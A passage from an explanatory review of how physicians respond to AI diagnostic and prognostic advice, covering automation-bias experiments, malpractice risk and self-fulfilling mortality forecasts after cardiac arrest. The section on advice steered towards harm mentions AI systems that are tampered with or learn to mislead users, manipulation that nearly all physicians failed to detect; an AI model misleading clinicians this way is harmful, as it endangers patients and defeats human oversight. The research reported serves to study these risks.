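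Physicians also make some of the AI's mistakes without seeing its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases chosen for their difficulty. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only about half. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they had seen it and 38.8% of the time if they hadn't.

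Counting every match as over-reliance would therefore overstate the assistant's influence about threefold. Even the remaining 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The assistant helped overall, as doctors who saw it included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for those who did not. However, the unaided doctors could not look anything up, although they normally would. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

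*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it matters that advice comes from an AI. Physicians read chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice made their diagnoses worse under either label. Some of physicians' apparent deference to AI may therefore be deference to advice in general.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

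Some of the largest effects come from breast imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the test set wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
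|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, though they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Every radiologist saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions they would have misread alone. The wrong suggestions probably did lower accuracy, because a reader who is right about 80% of the time with correct suggestions is unlikely to be right only 20% of the time with none. But the drop they caused could be much smaller than 60 points.

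The radiologists' overall accuracy also depends on how many errors the researchers put in. With 30% of suggestions wrong, inexperienced readers would be right on about 62% of mammograms:

$$0.7 \times 79.7\% + 0.3 \times 19.8\% = 61.7\%$$

If only 5% of suggestions had been wrong and the readers had followed them equally often, the figure would have been about 77%. But readers might follow wrong suggestions more often when errors are rare, because they may stop checking if they see one error a week, whereas an error every third or fourth case might make them suspicious. The high error rate exaggerates how often an AI would mislead a radiologist, but it could understate how readily the radiologist would follow a rare mistake.

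Results from actual screening are more encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds was no worse. A system can still mislead radiologists on the mammograms it gets wrong, even if it helps overall. Sánchez treats results from simulated reading experiments as a "signal" worth investigating, but not enough to establish the size of the effect in practice.

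A wrong rating doesn't always change the patient's care. The two lowest completed BI-RADS ratings, "negative" and "benign", both lead to routine screening, so confusing them makes no difference to her care. But a suggestion that changes a benign rating to a suspicious one can lead to a biopsy. The percentages in the table count both kinds of mistake as errors.

### Biased models and explanations

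Errors in real AI systems tend to follow patterns. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) imitated this with systematically biased models, such as one that tended to find pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians judged what had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points.

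Because the study measured unaided accuracy, we can work out roughly when such a tool would do more harm than good. If a share e of its forecasts had this bias, the gains and losses would cancel out when

$$2.9\,(1 - e) = 11.3\,e, \qquad e \approx 0.20$$

Clinicians would do better without the tool if more than about a fifth of its forecasts were biased. This estimate assumes that they would respond to a mixed system as they did to each model separately. The average also doesn't show which patients are harmed, since a bias tied to age harms only older patients.

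Explanations did little to protect the clinicians. Some saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used for its prediction, which might have revealed that it was relying on something irrelevant. With these images, the biased models still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which was 2.3 points less than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The highlighting shows which parts of the X-ray the model used but not why they led to a diagnosis, so a clinician who has already seen the prediction can easily find something there to support it.

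Written reasoning may be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. The advice came from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers did not correct its mistakes. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Neither a diagnosis with little or no explanation nor a ranked list of five possible diagnoses clearly improved accuracy.

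Radiologists also did worst with the ranked list when the AI was wrong. They gave the incorrect diagnosis at the top of the list in 63% to 80% of these cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. With step-by-step reasoning, they gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases, roughly the same as with hardly any explanation.

These rates are based on very few cases. GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong on seven of the 20 cases in the list format, five in the plain format and four in the step-by-step format. The mistakes also differed between formats, and some may have been more convincing than others. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases on which all the formats were right or all were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. Some of its apparent benefit may have come from GPT-4's better diagnoses in that format rather than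 from better checking by the radiologists.

The effect of an explanation also depends on who reads it. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, and correct explanations were no better than none. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which experienced primary care physicians stayed as accurate as before when an AI gave them wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more.

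That last result is hard to reconcile with the mammography experiment, in which even very experienced readers often followed wrong suggestions. The tasks may explain the difference. A family doctor can check an argument about symptoms against what she knows about the disease, but a radiologist given only a category for an ambiguous image has no argument to check. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same physicians both tasks.

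### A trial with AI-trained physicians

Hospitals often propose training staff to deal with over-reliance on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had already completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

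Physicians given error-free AI suggestions averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This is an average over all six cases, but only three had inserted errors, so the loss on those three was probably about twice as large.

The physicians could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. This choice makes the trial more realistic than one that shows suggestions automatically. But the average includes physicians whom the errors could hardly have affected, so the loss was presumably larger among those who read the flawed suggestions.

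Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training didn't fully protect physicians from wrong advice, but not whether it helped. The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference measures the effect of the errors, not the effect of giving physicians ChatGPT.

Physicians can also underuse good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance, although the model alone scored 92%. This trial and the Pakistani one together suggest that physicians are bad at telling which suggestions to follow, rather than that they follow all of them. Warning them to be more sceptical might only lead them to reject good advice instead of accepting bad advice, as it did with the overconfident AI in the city experiment.

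### Outcomes that contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians who follow a wrong forecast correct course once they see the results. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

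The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, which had 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. The physicians gave it to 89.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 55.7% of the others. From these rates, we can reconstruct what the average physician saw:

| AI's label | Patients treated | Of these, recovered | Patients untreated | Of these, recovered | Total recovered |
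|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive (30 patients) | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Less sensitive (30 patients) | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 |

About five more patients recovered in the first group, but only because the physicians had treated more of them. Someone who looked only at which patients got better would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the two labels' recovery rates among treated patients only, and these were the same.

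Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50, the difference between the 70% and 20% recovery rates. They gave it 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51.0 for the rest.

An individual physician had some excuse for rating the groups differently, because with so few treated patients under each label, recovery rates would differ by 18 points or more by chance alone for about one physician in five. But chance differences would favour each label equally often, so they can't explain why the average rating was higher for the patients whom the AI had called highly sensitive.

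The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that had no effect. Patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78.3% of patients labelled highly sensitive and 36.8% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero. On average, each physician left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated, enough to notice that those patients recovered just as often.

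In both experiments, the rating for the "highly sensitive" group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. If so, their large overestimate of the useless drug is mostly a mistake about cause and effect, and the AI's influence is the roughly 20-point gap between the labels. Vinas and colleagues had no group without labels, so they could not separate that mistake from the AI's influence.

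However, they had earlier found the same pattern when members of the public did the same task with labels that were not presented as an AI's. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

People in Li and Steyvers's dot-counting experiment learned to correct an overconfident AI within 50 trials, but physicians did not learn to do so in 60. The physicians had worse evidence to learn from. Participants in the dot task found out after every trial whether the AI had been right. The physicians found out only whether a patient had recovered, and some patients would have recovered under any treatment. The physicians' own choices also determined which evidence they collected.

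Deferring to the labels may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories and hadn't been told whether the system had been validated. Doctors generally learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot fully separate reasonable deference from bias, but argue that the recovery rates should at least have affected the ratings. The consequences for real patients would be the same either way. In the first experiment, patients with the unfavourable label missed out on an effective drug.

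### Advice steered towards harm

Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which 225 physicians received written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. When researchers designed the AI advice to steer them towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was aligned with good care.

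Those percentages measure how susceptible physicians are to bad advice, not how often AI harms patients, which also depends on how often such advice appears. If one decision in 100 came with steered advice and the physicians responded the same way, the share of harmful decisions would rise from 2.0% to about 2.5%. Ordinary errors are also less targeted. A dose that an AI gets wrong by accident was not selected to be persuasive, although language models tend to present their mistakes fluently. The experiment is most informative about systems that someone has tampered with or that have learned to mislead their users.

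According to the preprint, only two of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation. Yet about half of the targeted decisions were not harmful, so many physicians must have avoided the harmful choice without realising that anyone had tampered with the advice. A hospital that relies on staff to report a suspicious system could therefore leave manipulation undetected for a long time, even if staff reject much of the system's advice.

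Physicians do better when they can recognise unsafe advice. In a simulated intensive care room, doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, rejected the great majority of unsafe AI treatment recommendations and accepted most of the safe ones. They could compare each recommendation with a treatment plan they had already made, whereas the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw the label first and had no plan of their own.

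### Physicians' notes in ordinary practice

In a real clinic, a physician also talks to the patient, and most of the advice is not deliberately wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in two hospitals in western China. Two groups of patients talked to a chatbot called PreA before their appointment, one group with help from staff. PreA asked about their symptoms and gave the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. For the third group, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

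To find out whether specialists were copying PreA's conclusions, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who had not. It did little better than guessing. The two groups' recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also did not differ significantly. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's output.

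This is weaker evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong. Nobody inserted errors into PreA's output, and it seldom contradicted the specialists. Its diagnoses substantially agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of cases, and across history, diagnosis and tests the two disagreed in no more than 5.7%. The remaining notes were blank. If PreA mostly reached the conclusions the specialists would have reached on their own, their notes would look the same whether they had copied PreA or ignored it.

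A comparison of whole groups of notes could also miss a few important changes. If PreA had led specialists to misdiagnose ten of the roughly 1,400 patients who used it, those ten notes would have looked like ordinary notes about another disease, and a classifier would probably have missed them. The trial does make it unlikely that PreA caused a large, systematic shift in how specialists diagnose and treat patients.

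The specialists thought the reports influenced them. Seventy-two of the 111 found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its preliminary diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. On average they spent about 15 seconds on a report, and consultations were 28.7% shorter than in the group without PreA. Saving time is a benefit in hospitals where an appointment lasts four minutes, but it also leaves less time for questions that might reveal a mistake. A trial could test this without giving any patient false advice if independent doctors reviewed the cases in which PreA turned out to be wrong.

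### The legal risk of disagreeing

Regulators count on physicians to catch AI errors. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to the BMJ (2026). However, the law may make it risky for physicians to disagree with AI. Researchers quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) point out that doctors have to rely on AI to reduce errors while remaining responsible for knowing when to override it.

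*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reported on mock-jury experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. In one invented case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage. When jurors learned that an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient. In the other case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient. In both cases, jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

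The AI was right and the radiologist wrong in both cases, so jurors may have been responding more to a missed warning than to the disagreement itself. The experiments don't show how a jury would treat a doctor who followed an AI's wrong advice and harmed someone. But a radiologist has to decide before anyone knows who is right. If she thinks an AI's flag is a false alarm, she can overrule it and risk a lawsuit in which the flag is evidence against her, or order another scan, which is unlikely to get her sued. Bernstein worries that this will encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves. A patient who agrees to such a scan may not know that her radiologist considers it unnecessary.

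Doctors have less legal incentive to agree with the AI when it finds nothing. A radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow that the software missed can usually order a follow-up scan without much legal risk. If she trusts the software and the patient turns out to have cancer, the AI's agreement may help her with a jury, but she could still lose. Fear of a lawsuit should make doctors more likely to accept an AI's false alarms than its false reassurances. The experiments with wrong advice can't separate this motive from automation bias, because the patients were invented and the participants couldn't be sued.

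Jurors ruled against the radiologist less often when they learned the AI's error rate, so the system's record is useful to doctors as well as patients. A jury that hears that most of an AI's flags are false alarms can see why a competent radiologist might have dismissed one. Bettelheim also cites work by Bernstein's group, which found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's malpractice risk, if doctors have the time. The American Medical Association wants laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients and require AI companies to disclose how well their products perform.

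## Forecasts of death and the withdrawal of life support

Doctors who forecast that an unconscious patient won't recover often never find out whether they were right. If the family agrees to stop life support, the patient nearly always dies, whether or not the forecast was correct. Researchers who deliberately give physicians wrong advice in experiments don't have this problem, because they know what the right advice would have been.

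Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe such a patient, a 62-year-old they call Hans, in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His physician and family agree to withdraw treatment because his prognosis is poor. Mertens and colleagues think this can be a highly reasonable decision, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the error. In the United States, withdrawal of life support is the leading cause of death after cardiac arrest and occurs in 40–80% of comatose survivors, according to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*.

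### How doctors make the forecast

A cardiac arrest cuts off the brain's oxygen, and many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart the heart. To estimate how badly the brain is injured, doctors check whether the pupils react to light and whether the patient blinks when something touches the eye. They record the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG) and test whether stimulating a nerve in the arm produces a signal in the cortex. They also look for signs of injury on brain scans and measure a protein that damaged nerve cells release into the blood.

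Machine learning can contribute at several of these steps. Some models interpret EEGs or brain scans, and others estimate the risk of death from intensive care data. *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that predict death and neurological recovery, and reports that some appear to outperform traditional scores. But hospitals still make little use of prognostic models in intensive care, and there is little evidence that the models improve outcomes, according to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

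Most of what is known about mistaken prognoses after cardiac arrest therefore comes from conventional tests. This evidence is still relevant to AI, because withdrawing life support hides a wrong prognosis whether a model or a doctor made it, and because the models are trained on the records of patients whose doctors used those tests.

### Consent on the patient's behalf

An unconscious patient can't consent, so a surrogate, usually a relative or legal representative, may have to decide for her. Depending on the country, withdrawal of life support can rest on the surrogate's consent, a physician's authorisation or both. In the international trial described in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, the treating physicians decide on withdrawal, together with relatives or a legal representative where local law requires it.

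*Part 11* (2025), an American Heart Association guideline on care after cardiac arrest, acknowledges that surrogates commonly rely on the treatment team's estimate of the chance of recovery. Few surrogates could check this estimate. They also have to work out what kind of recovery, and what chance of it, the patient would have thought worth the treatment. A daughter may know that her father would have accepted months in hospital for a 10% chance of living independently, but not for a 10% chance of waking up and needing constant care.

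The phrase "poor outcome" can mislead a patient's family. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for death, severe disability and moderately severe disability a year after the arrest. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) counts leaving hospital conscious as a good outcome, even if the patient depends on others. The same patient could therefore have a good outcome by one definition and a poor one by the other. A family told that a poor outcome is 95% likely needs to know how much of that 95% is the chance of death.

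### How a forecast makes itself come true

Suppose doctors forecast that 100 comatose patients will die. They withdraw treatment from 80, all of whom die, and continue treating the other 20, of whom 12 die. The forecast looks 92% right because 92 of the 100 patients died. It is realistic to assume that all 80 would die after withdrawal. In *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, a hospital study of a blood test, 68 of 69 patients died in hospital after doctors withdrew treatment on the basis of a neurological forecast.

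Only the outcomes of the 20 patients who stayed on treatment could test the forecast, and 12 of them (60%) died. If the other 80 had also received treatment and died at the same rate, 48 of them would have died, making 60 deaths in all. On that assumption, the other 32 died because doctors believed the forecast.

In general, if doctors withdraw treatment from a share w of the patients and a share d of the rest die anyway, the forecast appears to be right this often:

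$$\text{apparent accuracy} = w + (1 - w)\,d$$

With w = 0.8 and d = 0.6, this gives 0.92. If the doctors had trusted the forecast more and withdrawn treatment from 95 patients, and the other five had died at the same rate as before, the forecast would have looked 98% right. In the original example, a system that gave every patient a 92% chance of death would look perfectly calibrated, although the true risk with treatment might be 60%.

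The 80 would probably not have fared like the 20, because doctors and families tend to stop treatment for the patients with the worst test results, who would have died more often even with continued treatment. Goetze and colleagues found signs of this in 39 patients whom they had left out of their main analysis because doctors withdrew treatment early. The nerve test produced no signal in the cortex in 48% of those tested, compared with 7% of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment and none of those who recovered.

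The assumption can also be wrong in the other direction. Families sometimes stop treatment because the patient is old, has other serious illnesses or said she would not want it. The brains of these patients might have recovered better than the brains of patients who stayed on treatment. Doctors who expect a patient to die may also treat her less intensively, even if they never withdraw life support, so some of the 12 deaths might have been avoidable too.

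The 100 outcomes can't settle which of these effects is larger:

| Deaths among the 80 if treatment had continued | Deaths among all 100 | Patients who would have survived with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 92 | 8 |
| 72 | 84 | 16 |
| 48 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | 12 | 88 |

A surrogate who wants treatment continued if the chance of survival is at least 10% would agree to stop after a forecast of 92% mortality. If all 80 patients would have died anyway, the forecast was correct and she interpreted it correctly. In every other row, a correct forecast would have led her to continue. Whether the forecast's error changed her decision therefore depends on how many of the 80 would have died anyway, which nobody observed.

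Elmer and colleagues faced the same problem with 2,391 real patients at one American centre. Of these, 620 recovered consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 1,431 died after doctors withdrew or limited treatment, or from organ failure or a further arrest. The share of patients who could have recovered therefore lies between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have, and 86%, if all of them could have.

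To narrow that range, the researchers showed each of the 1,431 cases to three or four members of a panel of 38 experts and asked how likely the patient would have been to wake up and leave hospital if treatment had continued. At least one reviewer put the chance at 1% or more in 63.8% of cases, but all of them did so in only 15.9%. In 85.8% of cases, every reviewer put the chance below 10%. The experts' estimates would seldom have changed the decision of a surrogate who needed a 10% chance to continue treatment, but they might often have changed the decision of one who needed only 1%.

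Nobody can check these estimates against what would have happened if life support had continued. The experts gave at least a 25% chance of recovery to each of 30 patients who had in fact recovered. But they had trained in a field where withdrawing life support keeps doctors from discovering their mistakes, and they knew that the 1,431 patients had died. Both facts could have made them too pessimistic.

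### Accurate models that cause harm

Hospitals that install a prediction model usually check whether its forecasts remain accurate once doctors are using them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can pass this check and still have harmed patients. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because it has side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the better forecast, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients it helped.

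Some invented numbers show why the hospital might not notice. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat them all:

| Tumour | Six-month survivors when everyone received radiotherapy | Six-month survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. It rises because the patients harmed by the policy already had a bad forecast.

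If the hospital had previously treated nobody and then began treating the patients with good forecasts, a rise in the AUROC would mean that treatment had helped them. A rise can therefore reflect lives saved or lives lost, depending on what the hospital did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive these results for a simple case in which the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no characteristic. Real intensive care is more complicated, so the AUROC alone can't be used there as a test for harm.

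A calibration check would have exposed the change in this example, because the model predicted a 40% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the hospital might conclude that the forecast was simply too high and retrain the model to predict 20%. Patients would then get an accurate forecast while still going without a treatment that works.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe how this could happen in intensive care. Their hypothetical hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so she doesn't get ECMO, and dies. The hospital also withholds ECMO from similar patients, and when it retrains the model on their deaths, the forecast for such patients falls to 0%. If the machines improve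 in the meantime, nobody will find out that these patients could now benefit. Conversely, if doctors act on a model's warnings of dangerously low blood pressure and prevent it, the model can appear to have exaggerated the risk.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it was useless for choosing treatment. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. Such a model might still help a family prepare for a death. And a model that changed nothing isn't necessarily harmless to rely on. If doctors have always withdrawn treatment from patients with a certain EEG pattern, a model trained on their records will learn that such patients die. It will stay well calibrated as long as doctors keep withdrawing treatment, even if some of those patients could have recovered.

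*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That could stop a model from learning from deaths it had helped to cause. However, the patients left in the data would tend to be less badly injured, so the model would have the least data on the patients most likely to have life support withdrawn. Another approach is to predict what would happen under a specified treatment, such as four more weeks of intensive care. This requires records of similar patients who received that treatment, and no statistical adjustment can supply those records if every hospital stops treatment early.

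### Patients whose treatment continued

The most direct evidence comes from patients whom doctors kept treating despite a bad forecast. Goetze and colleagues followed 101 people in eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning at most moderate disability. The table shows how many patients had a test result that predicted a poor outcome, and how many of those had a good one:

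| Unfavourable result | Patients by day 7 | Forecast wrong | Patients by day 14 | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil and corneal reflexes | 24 | 5 (21%) | 17 | 1 (6%) |
| Highly malignant EEG | 18 | 2 (11%) | 24 | 0 |
| Two or more unfavourable results | 15 | 1 (7%) | 16 | 0 |

These percentages differ from the false-positive rates that medical papers usually report. For the reflexes in the first week, the false-positive rate was 17.2%, because five of the 29 tested patients who recovered had absent reflexes. A family that has just been told to expect a poor outcome needs to know how often such forecasts are wrong, which was five times in 24.

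Relying on a single test in the first week would therefore have been dangerous. Requiring two unfavourable results was much safer, but still gave the wrong forecast for one patient, who had an unfavourable EEG and absent reflexes in the first week but neither in the second. If doctors had stopped treatment on day 7, the patient's death would have made the forecast look correct.

No errors had appeared by day 14, which is reassuring, but 16 patients are too few to show that the forecast is almost never wrong. A forecast that is wrong 10% of the time would still have about a 19% chance of making no errors in 16 patients. To be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 such forecasts without an error.

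Larger studies had similar results. For legal, cultural or religious reasons, doctors in some countries and communities rarely or never withdraw life support, which limits the self-fulfilling effect. According to Goetze and colleagues, a Korean registry and an Italian study of this kind found no patient with a good outcome who had any of the recommended pairs of unfavourable results. Youn, Park and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest*, tested the European guidelines' full procedure in two groups of Korean patients and also found no false predictions of a poor outcome. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes patients whose doctors kept treating them despite poor findings, and who left hospital still in a coma or unresponsive. Long-term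 follow-up found no unexpected late recoveries.

The best evidence suggests that a careful forecast, based on several tests that agree, is rarely wrong. This is strong evidence against the claim that most withdrawals end lives that doctors could have saved. The evidence doesn't completely rule out a self-fulfilling effect, because doctors and families in the German study knew the test results and could have limited treatment later.

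The tests achieve that reliability by leaving many patients without a clear forecast. The European procedure identified only about 60% of the Korean patients who later had a poor outcome. In the German study, two or more unfavourable results identified fewer than a quarter. A machine-learning model could help hospitals most with the remaining patients, whose conventional tests are inconclusive, but the 0% error rates do not apply to these patients.

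### What guidelines require

Current guidelines are meant to keep doctors from acting on an early or isolated finding. According to the Resuscitation Council UK's summary of the *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025* (2025), doctors should wait at least 72 hours after the heart restarts and make sure that sedatives aren't distorting the tests. A poor outcome is then likely if at least two of six signs are present. The signs, none of which is an AI forecast, are absent reflexes, no cortical response to the nerve test, a highly malignant EEG, a high level of the nerve-cell protein, prolonged muscle jerks and extensive injury on a scan.

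The American Heart Association also advises against relying on any single finding. It counts the 72 hours from when the patient's temperature is normal and sedation has stopped, which typically means waiting at least five days if doctors cooled the patient. If the tests disagree, doctors can keep observing and test again.

The European guidelines also recommend that doctors keep the discussion about withdrawal separate from the assessment of the brain, since the decision should also reflect the patient's wishes, age and other illnesses. A trial described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* separates the two further by having an outside physician make the forecast. This physician doesn't know which treatment the patient received in the trial and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. A hospital could similarly give the family an AI forecast as a probability,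 without a label such as "futile".

Doctors often don't follow this advice. In the study by Elmer and colleagues, doctors who withdrew treatment because of a poor neurological prognosis did so a median of 76 hours after the arrest, and within 37 hours for a quarter of these patients. A German study, *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, found that doctors limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. Some of these decisions may have been based on the patient's wishes or other illnesses.

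### The cost of waiting

Waiting longer reduces errors, but it also prolongs treatment for patients who won't recover. Of the 68 patients with a poor outcome in the German study, 43 died within the year, after an average of about three months. Another 16 were alive with severe disability. Some of these patients or their families may have been grateful for the time, but other patients probably went through months of intensive care and rehabilitation that they would have refused.

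Among the 15 patients with two unfavourable results in the first week, a policy of waiting another week would have protected the one who recovered and prolonged treatment for the 14 who did poorly. Many families would accept that, since another week in intensive care is a small burden compared with losing a life, though the wait is harder for those at the bedside. Longer waits are harder to justify because each additional week uncovers fewer mistakes.

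Elmer and colleagues stress that a surrogate can make an ethically sound decision to stop treatment even when recovery is possible. The patient may have feared severe disability more than death, or found intensive care intolerable. If her family would stop treatment whenever the chance of recovery was below 20%, their decision is the same whether the true chance is 1% or 7%, and waiting for a more exact figure only prolongs treatment they believe she wouldn't want. The demand for near-certainty makes most sense when nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, or when she would have wanted every chance of recovery.

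### Measuring the effect on families

None of these guidelines and studies reports how an AI forecast changes a family's decision. In experiments, physicians often follow wrong AI advice, but relatives may not. Relatives usually hear the forecast from a doctor, who may soften it, dispute it or not mention that it came from a machine, and they know things about the patient that the doctor doesn't know and the model wasn't given.

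Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or units to use a model or not. Such a trial could show, without deceiving anyone, whether the model leads to more or earlier withdrawals of life support. It would measure the effect of having the forecast, not the effect of the forecast's errors. A lower death rate also wouldn't by itself prove that the model had helped, because some of the additional survivors might be in a condition they would have rejected.

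To find out whether an error in a forecast changed a decision, doctors could ask the surrogate, before giving the forecast, what chance of recovery the patient would have considered worth further treatment. Researchers could later compare that threshold with the forecast and with the recovery rate of similar patients elsewhere whose treatment continued. Suppose a daughter says her father would have wanted treatment if he had at least a 5% chance, then hears a forecast of 1% and agrees to stop. If 7% of similar patients recovered, the error probably changed her decision, though it probably wouldn't have if her threshold had been 10%. Her answer would be a guess made under great stress, and the comparison would depend on how closely her father resembled the patients elsewhere.

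## Risk estimates shown to patients before surgery and childbirth

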